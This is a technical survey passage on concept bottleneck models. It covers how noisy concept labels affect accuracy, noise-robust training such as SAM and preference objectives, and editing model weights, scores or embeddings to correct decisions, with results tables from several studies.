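Joint training keeps much more of the accuracy. At 40% noise, a jointly trained model named 50.1% of the birds correctly, but only 57.3% of its concepts were right, far fewer than if it had marked them all "absent". A concept embedding model on a ResNet18 behaved similarly, with 54.5% species accuracy and 60.0% concept accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck on a ResNet18 got 81.3% of the concepts right but named only 0.9% of the birds correctly. Joint training probably keeps species accuracy higher through information leakage, since the class labels help to shape the concept scores.

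Labels that are consistently wrong also reduce accuracy less than labels that are randomly wrong. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 concepts apply to each bird species, and report that its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. That would be worse than guessing on yes-or-no labels, so the figure may count only features marked "present". A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% accuracy, a loss of 5.8 points, whereas 10% random noise lowered accuracy by almost three times as much.

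ChatGPT gave one answer per species, so all images of a species got the same labels. Systematic errors in these labels can mainly distort what the concepts mean, because a readout can use any set of labels that differs between species, even if the labels are wrong. Random flips can mainly reduce the accuracy of the decisions, because they give images of the same species different labels, which makes the species harder to learn.

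### Why the frozen backbone suffered so little

In the Elements test, the fixed rule was still 98% accurate with 25% random noise in the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues say this is because random errors cancel out in training. But that requires enough examples, and the test also differed from the bird experiment in several other ways.

The fixed rule came from the true concepts, so label noise could not affect it, whereas Park and colleagues fitted their readout to faulty labels. They tested part of this explanation by refitting the readout to the scores. At 30% noise, this raised accuracy by 24 points, but only to 47.0%, so the readout explains only some of the difference.

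The damage from wrong labels may depend on which parts of the model are trained. In the Elements test, noise could affect only the concept layer and the readout. Park and colleagues also trained the network, InceptionV3, which has millions of adjustable weights. A network that size can memorise wrong labels of individual images, while a linear layer has much less capacity to do so. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Park and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with a frozen network. With 20% noise, species accuracy fell from 69.1% to 49.1% for a ResNet18 and from 73.7% to 31.1% for a vision transformer. The choice of network evidently matters, but both were fine-tuned, so the comparison does not show whether freezing the network would reduce the loss.

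Flipping labels at random harms rare concepts most, because most of the "present" labels then belong to images without the concept. Koh and colleagues kept only bird concepts found in at least ten species because, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), they feared that rarer ones would have too few positive examples. A concept found in exactly ten of the 200 species appears in about 240 of the 4,796 training images. If 40% of the labels are flipped, 144 of these images keep the label "present", but about 1,820 images without the concept gain it, so only 7% of the "present" labels are correct.

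**How many examples there are.** Noise and rarity together determine how many images the labels are really worth. Let *p* be the share of images that show the concept, γ the probability of a flip, and *q* = γ + (1 − 2γ)*p* the share labelled "present" afterwards. For the difference of means, *N* noisy labels fix the direction about as precisely as

*N* · (1 − 2γ)² · *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

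clean ones, provided that the concept accounts for little of the embeddings' overall spread. The table applies this to a bird concept found in 5% of the images and to a colour in Elements, which appears in a third of the images if all classes are equally common.

| Labels flipped | "Present" labels that are right, bird concept | "Present" labels that are right, Elements colour | Clean labels that 100 noisy ones are worth, bird concept | Clean labels that 100 noisy ones are worth, Elements colour |
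|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 82% | 25 | 61 |
| 20% | 17% | 67% | 10 | 33 |
| 25% | 14% | 60% | 6 | 23 |
| 30% | 11% | 54% | 3 | 14 |
| 40% | 7% | 43% | 0.8 | 4 |

At 40% noise, the 4,796 bird labels for this concept are about as informative as 38 clean ones, only two of which would be positive. The formula treats each concept separately and assumes a difference of means, so it does not predict the accuracy of a deep network. It does show that 25% noise would be a much harder test on rare bird concepts than it is in Elements.

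The results on AwA2, the animal dataset, fit this account. It has about 750 images per class, compared with 59 in the bird dataset, and at 20% noise its accuracy fell by 4 points, compared with 24 for the birds. But AwA2 also has fewer classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of images per class. Park and colleagues likewise suspect that noise obscures rare but informative concepts. They show that noise makes all concepts look about equally common, but they did not test the effect of rarity by itself.

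Freezing the backbone may not be enough to prevent wrong labels from reducing accuracy. If a PCBM learns a concept from 50 images that contain it and 50 that don't, and 25% of the labels are wrong, those images would be equivalent to only about 25 correctly labelled ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the bird labels to study the errors, but did not report how accurate a bottleneck trained on those labels would be.

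### Training that resists noise

If all images of a class share the same concepts, the simplest way to correct wrong labels is a majority vote within each class. With 24 images per species and 20% random noise, a vote would leave fewer than one label in a thousand wrong. As with the bird annotations, it would also erase any real differences in concepts between images of the same class.

Park and colleagues instead changed the way the network learns. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights *w* whose loss stays low even if they shift slightly, by minimising

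max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of loss(*w* + ε)

In each step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Earlier work attributes its resistance to noise to an implicit penalty on large activations and final-layer weights.

On the birds, SAM raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. On the animals, it raised accuracy by 3.4 and 4.7 points. Accuracy on the susceptible bird concepts rose by about 4 points at both noise levels, and accuracy on the other concepts hardly changed.

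But SAM also raised accuracy on the birds by 4.7 points without any noise, so much of the gain probably comes from better training in general. Another comparison, with separately tuned settings, included label smoothing, which makes the targets less extreme, and symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels. At 20% noise, SAM reached 50.4%, symmetric cross-entropy 48.0% and label smoothing 46.8%. SAM's accuracy here was no higher than ordinary training reached in the main experiment. At 30% noise, symmetric cross-entropy was slightly ahead of SAM, with 27.0% against 26.6%.

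SAM may help a post-hoc model less. A linear concept layer trained with the usual loss for yes-or-no labels has no separate sharp and flat minima, so SAM could at most act as a penalty on the weights.

### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

A person who can correct only a few concepts should start with those that noise has damaged most. When Park and colleagues did this in a simulation, correcting a single concept raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points at 20% and 30% noise. Identifying these concepts requires a model trained on clean labels, which isn't available in practice. Park and colleagues therefore used uncertainty as a stand-in and corrected the concepts with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. The table gives species accuracy in percent after ten corrections.

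| Training | Order of corrections | No noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 76.8 | 62.1 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary | Most uncertain first | 87.0 | 82.0 | 10.7 |
| SAM | Random | 81.1 | 65.6 | 7.1 |
| SAM | Most uncertain first | 90.9 | 85.1 | 12.4 |

The order of the corrections affects accuracy far more than SAM does. At 20% noise, ten well-chosen corrections raise the model's accuracy above the 74.3% that a model trained on clean labels reaches without corrections. At 40% noise, nothing in the table helps much.

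Park and colleagues also prove that uncertainty picks out the right concepts, but only by assuming that all readout weights are about the same size. In their own results, the damage is greatest where the weights are largest. Their measurements are better support, since uncertainty and susceptibility rose together among the susceptible concepts, although there was no clear relation among the other bird concepts.

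In these simulations, the person is always right. In other tests by Park and colleagues, models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy when a few corrections were wrong, while models trained on noisy labels lost much more. The latent class model of Park (2026) can allow for mistaken answers. When 20% of the answers about birds were wrong, it scored 93.7 on a measure that summarises performance over a series of corrections, and no other model scored above 84.0.

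### Preferring a label without trusting it

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for training language models on people's preferences. Its training objective requires only that the given label be better than the model's prediction, not that it be correct.

For each concept, the model draws a guess *c*′ from its predicted probabilities. If π(*c*) is the probability that it gives to the label *c*, and it has no prior preference between "present" and "absent", the loss is

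−log σ(log π(*c*) − log π(*c*′))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). If the guess matches the label, the loss is constant and the model learns nothing from that concept. If the guess differs, the loss equals the ordinary one, −log π(*c*). A mismatch has the probability 1 − π(*c*), so on average the objective multiplies the ordinary gradient by that number. For a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. For a label to which it gives 0.1, it shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81.

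Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb the gradient less with the new objective than with the ordinary loss. The proof compares absolute sizes, so halving the learning rate would pass the same test. Relative to other labels, those that contradict the model's predictions count for more than they do with the ordinary loss. A clearer effect is that the model becomes less confident. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the ordinary loss drives the probability of a present concept towards 0.80 and the new objective drives it towards 0.67, both of which are still above 0.5.

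The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Penaloza and colleagues trained joint models on a fine-tuned ResNet34. In one test on the birds, they altered labels within groups of related concepts, for example by changing a wing's label from red to brown.

| Groups altered | Species accuracy, ordinary loss | Species accuracy, preference objective | Concept AUROC, ordinary loss | Concept AUROC, preference objective |
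|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 0.741 | 0.796 | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 0.719 | 0.793 | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 0.681 | 0.784 | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 0.682 | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.695 |

With the new objective, noise in the concept labels lowered species accuracy by only two points, but it lowered concept AUROC from 0.952 to 0.695. One would expect joint training to preserve the decisions better than the concepts.

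In a more realistic test, Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels that the bird annotators had given the highest confidence rating and 40% of those given the lowest. The preference objective raised species accuracy from 0.733 to 0.793 and concept AUROC from 0.876 to 0.913.

The preference objective is likely to help a post-hoc model less. In the sequential scheme, where class labels cannot influence the concepts, it raised species accuracy on clean bird labels only from 0.730 to 0.741, and concept AUROC from 0.928 to 0.931. Penaloza and colleagues report no results for the objective in this scheme with added noise.

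## What can a person change by editing concepts, and when does it work?

A person can use a concept bottleneck to change a model in two ways. Koh and colleagues introduced a method for models trained on concept labels, in which a person corrects a concept score to change the decision for one input only. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed editing the weights of the readout in PCBMs, which changes the rule for every input.

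### Deleting a weight

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested edits on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by which objects appear together. Each model had to tell five classes apart, and one class appeared with a different object in the test images than in the training images. In one case, all training images of tables also showed a dog, while the test images showed tables with cats. A PCBM trained on such images can learn to treat "dog" as evidence for "table".

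They compared three remedies over ten such shifts:

- *Pruning* sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.
- *Pruning with rescaling* also multiplies the remaining positive weights for "table" by 1 + (sum of pruned weights)/(sum of remaining weights), which restores their original total.
- *Retraining* fits the PCBM to images from the test distribution. It serves as a benchmark, because the edits need no such images.

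| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Retrained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| PCBM-h | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Pruning with rescaling achieved almost half of the gain from retraining, but most of that improvement came from the rescaling. Pruning alone raised the PCBM's accuracy on five shifts and lowered it on three, while pruning with rescaling raised it on eight and lowered it on none. PCBM-h gained less than the PCBM (0.058 against 0.093), as expected if its residual path still passes on information about the dog.

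An invented example shows why rescaling matters so much. Suppose "table" has weights of 0.6 for wood, 0.4 for legs and 1.0 for dog, and a test image scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 on these concepts. The logit for "table" is 0.9, just below a rival class at 1.0. Pruning "dog" lowers it to 0.8. Rescaling then doubles the other two weights, which raises the logit to 1.6, and the model correctly predicts "table".

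If the dog score were −0.5 instead of 0.1, pruning alone would help by raising the logit from 0.3 to 0.8. The effect of pruning therefore depends on where the score's zero lies. In a PCBM that zero is partly arbitrary because the score leaves out the SVM's constant, so two models that make identical predictions can respond differently to the same edit.

Rescaling also makes the results harder to interpret. The accuracies for single shifts are all fractions with a denominator of 36, 39 or 50, so they apparently cover only test images of the shifted class. Larger positive weights for "table" can make the model predict "table" more often, whatever the image shows, which raises accuracy on tables even if accuracy on other classes falls. Rescaling the weights without pruning "dog" would have shown how much of the gain came from rescaling alone.

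### Letting people choose what to delete

In practice, nobody tells the user which concept is misleading. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to edit models for nine new shifts. These models used CLIP text vectors for ConceptNet terms. For each shift, the participants saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the shifted class. They then chose which concepts to remove, and didn't see the model's accuracy until the end.

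The table gives accuracy on the shifted class. Random and greedy pruning each removed as many of the ten concepts as the participant did, but greedy pruning used the test results to choose which ones.

| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Participants | Greedy pruning | Retrained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| PCBM-h | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |

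The participants removed 3.65 concepts per model on average and took about 34 seconds. All 30 improved average accuracy over the nine shifts, but only eight improved it on every shift. The gains varied widely. The PCBM's accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.787 for keyboards that had always appeared with cats, but only from 0.580 to 0.607 for paintings that had always appeared with lamps.

This study is better evidence than the first, because its comparison with random pruning rules out that any deletion would have helped. It also reports accuracy over all five classes, which rose from 0.803 to 0.822 on average for the PCBM. The gain of 0.099 on one class would alone have raised that figure by 0.020, so the other classes lost almost nothing.

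The residual path hardly reduced the gain here (0.094 with it, 0.099 without). This may be because the text concepts left less for the path to add, but the two experiments also used different shifts and backbones.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Midavaine and colleagues could not reproduce these gains. In their MetaShift experiment, the PCBM's accuracy was 0.8637 before editing, 0.8639 after pruning and 0.8638 after pruning with rescaling. Their accuracy before editing is so much higher that they may have measured it over all classes. If so, a gain of 0.093 on one of five classes would still have raised overall accuracy by almost 0.02.

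Their user study had worse results. Accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.733 when users chose which concepts to prune, to 0.741 with random pruning and to 0.747 with greedy pruning. Since even greedy pruning lowered accuracy, the users' judgement is unlikely to be the problem. Deleting positive weights without enough compensation would produce this pattern.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, repeated the pruning without rescaling. They used a sparse linear readout on concept scores from a frozen image–text model, with about ten concepts per class. Over six MetaShift shifts, accuracy across all classes fell from 0.850 to 0.781. In one shift, beds appeared with cats in the training images and with dogs in the test images. Pruning "cat" reduced the share of beds the model recognised from 78% to zero.

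Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat, but the unedited model correctly classified most of the test images, which contained dogs instead of cats. Either the "cat" score also responds to dogs, or pruning lowered the logit for "bed" on nearly every image. The second explanation is likely if the linear model used the same scores as their own method, which run from 0 to 1, because deleting a positive weight on such a score can almost never raise the logit.

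Their own method replaces each weight with a curve learned from decision trees. The same edits lowered its accuracy much less, from 0.848 to 0.831, but still did not improve it on average.

### Does deleting a concept remove the feature?

Even a successful edit does not show that the model has stopped using the dog. Suppose the presence of a dog moves the embedding by *p* = (1, 0, 0). The learned dog vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the carpet vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and both concepts have a weight of 1 for "table". A dog then raises the "table" logit by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. After pruning "dog", it still raises the logit by 0.6, because the carpet vector points partly towards dogs. Rescaling doubles the carpet weight, which increases the effect to 1.2.

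Pruning also deletes the part of the dog vector that lies along the second axis, which may have been useful for recognising tables. To test whether the feature is gone, one would have to add a dog to a picture, or remove one, and see whether the logit changes. The accuracy figures from MetaShift can't show whether it is gone. A gain in accuracy after an informed deletion suggests that the score tracked something misleading in the training images, but this could be a dog, a cat or the living rooms where people photograph their pets.

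Bénard and colleagues provide more direct evidence in a second experiment, which uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, landbirds mostly appear on land and waterbirds on water. The researchers sorted the concepts into those about birds and those about backgrounds, then either deleted the weights on the background concepts or refitted the readout on the bird concepts alone. The table gives the linear model's accuracy.

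| Edit | All four groups | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 0.997 | 0.612 | 0.883 | 0.221 |
| Refitted on bird concepts | 0.716 | 0.996 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.352 |

Deleting the weights without refitting reduced overall accuracy to 0.500, no better than guessing. Refitting helped and needed only the original training images. Yet a model that used only concepts such as "hooked seabird beak" still recognised 77% of waterbirds on water and 35% of those on land. The background must be affecting the scores for the bird concepts, so removing every concept named after a background does not eliminate the background's effect on predictions.

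Refitting can restore the problem, because the remaining scores can carry the same misleading evidence into the readout. Enouen and Galhotra, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, therefore use the deleted concepts to guide retraining. Their method, CBDebug, turns the user's choices into extra labels for individual training images, then applies standard techniques for reducing bias. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier retraining methods, including on PCBMs.

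Users can also edit only the concepts on the list. If "dog" is missing, they have no "dog" weight to delete, even though other concept vectors may carry information about dogs.

### What value should a corrected score have?

A doctor who sees no veil on a lesion may want to correct that lesion's veil score without changing the rule. In a model that outputs a probability for each concept, she can set the veil probability to 0. A PCBM's score is an inner product with no upper or lower limit, so it has no obvious value for "absent".

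The choice of replacement score can change the diagnosis. The lesion in the worked example has a veil score of 1.5 and a margin of 1.0 in favour of malignant, and each unit of the veil score adds 1.2 to the margin. If the veil's SVM has a constant of −4, its boundary between "present" and "absent" lies at a score of 1.0. Setting the veil score to 1.0 reduces the margin to 0.4, which gives a 60% probability of malignant. Setting it to 0 reduces the margin to −0.8 and the probability to 31%.

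For models whose concept outputs have no fixed range, Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the model's outputs for "absent" and the 95th for "present". This works badly for rare concepts. If only 2% of lesions have a veil, the 95th percentile of even a perfect veil score falls among lesions without one. Another option is to use the average score of the images used to learn the concept, but if those images come from another dataset, their scores may have a different range from the task's.

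The other difficulty is that overwriting one score leaves the rest unchanged. In the worked example, the veil and streak vectors overlap, so after the doctor corrects the veil score, the streak score still contains part of the supposed veil. If the model has more concepts than the embedding has entries, the corrected scores may not correspond to any possible embedding.

### Correcting the embedding

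Laguna and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by editing the embedding, from which the network's later layers compute a new answer. Their probe *q* gives each concept a probability. For the corrected values *c*′, the edited embedding *z*′ minimises

λ · *L*(*q*(*z*′), *c*′) + ‖*z* − *z*′‖

Here *L* is the probe's error on the corrected values, and λ sets the weight of that error relative to the distance from the original embedding *z*. The list *c*′ contains the true values of the corrected concepts and the model's predictions for all others, so the method tends to keep related concepts close to their original predictions.

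Such edits may not change a network's decision because the decision never depended on the concepts. Laguna and colleagues measure how much edits help with *intervenability*, the average reduction in the network's prediction error when someone corrects its concepts. They then fine-tune the layers after *z* to predict well from edited embeddings, correcting a random half of the concepts each time. The layers that compute *z* stay frozen.

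They compared the method with post-hoc bottlenecks that also gave each concept a probability. All corrections were simulated with the dataset's labels.

| Data | Original network | Post-hoc bottleneck | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all relevant concepts known | Improved | Improved strongly | Improved most |
| Synthetic, 30 of 120 concepts known | Improved | Got worse | Improved more than the original |
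| Animals (AwA2) | Improved | Improved strongly | Improved strongly |
| Chest x-rays (MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert) | No benefit | Little benefit, none or harm | Improved |

The post-hoc bottleneck failed where the concepts were incomplete or the task was hard. Laguna and colleagues suspect information leakage, meaning that the scores may also carry information about the 90 missing concepts, which is lost when someone replaces the scores with true values. Adding a residual path did not make corrections more effective.

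Fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on the MIMIC-CXR x-rays. Without any corrections, the fine-tuned network had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original and 0.801 for the post-hoc bottleneck. But on the bird dataset, both the fine-tuned network and the post-hoc bottleneck were visibly worse than the original before corrections.

The result also depends on the measure of distance between embeddings. With cosine distance instead of ordinary distance, corrections slightly lowered the original network's AUROC on the animals. A large λ can push *z*′ well outside the range of real embeddings, where the later layers have had no training.

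The method needs a labelled validation set, and these sets were not always small. The one for AwA2 had about 7,500 images with 85 labels each, and the one for MIMIC-CXR had about 5,400 with 13 each. On the synthetic data, corrections still worked well with labels for only about 50 examples, whereas the post-hoc bottleneck got considerably worse with less data. The method also worked on CIFAR-10 with labels from CLIP, but the simulated user in that test supplied CLIP's labels as the truth, so the test does not show how the model would respond to a person who disagrees with CLIP.

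### Passing a correction on to related concepts

If a doctor confirms one sign of melanoma, others that often accompany it become more likely. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) add such dependencies to an existing bottleneck model by learning how its concepts vary together (*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*). The existing model has already been trained on concept labels, so "post-hoc" here refers only to the added part.

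The model treats the concepts' logits as a multivariate normal distribution with the means μ, which come from the existing model, and a covariance matrix Σ, which the new part learns. Suppose a user changes the logits of a set *S* of concepts to η′. The means of the remaining concepts *R* then become

μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S)

If two concept logits each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6, raising the first logit from −1 to 3 raises the second by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If their covariance were zero, the second logit would not change.

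Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method only on the bird dataset. The last column summarises accuracy over a series of corrections, starting with the most uncertain concept. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Species accuracy without corrections | Training time (seconds) | Score over a series of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 7,204 | 0.955 |
| With covariance added afterwards | 68.4% | 740 extra | 0.968 |
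| With covariance added and trained on corrections | 68.2% | 14,084 extra | 0.970 |
| Covariance trained with the whole model | 65.5% | 8,134 | 0.967 |

Adding the covariance takes little computation and makes corrections more effective. But after only a few corrections, which is all a busy user is likely to make, the version that had not been trained with corrections did worse than the model trained as a whole. The bird data also make this a favourable test. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so correcting one concept makes the others much easier to predict. This may not hold for medical signs that vary from patient to patient.

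The method learns its covariance from training images that are each labelled for all 112 concepts, and the builder of a PCBM usually lacks such labels. One could instead use the same update with the covariance of the PCBM's own scores, *C*Σ*Cᵀ*, where Σ is now the covariance of the embeddings and can be estimated from unlabelled images. But this covariance would describe how the scores vary together, not how the true concepts do. If the horse vector leans towards grass, correcting the "grass" score upwards would also raise the "horse" score, even in an image of an empty field.
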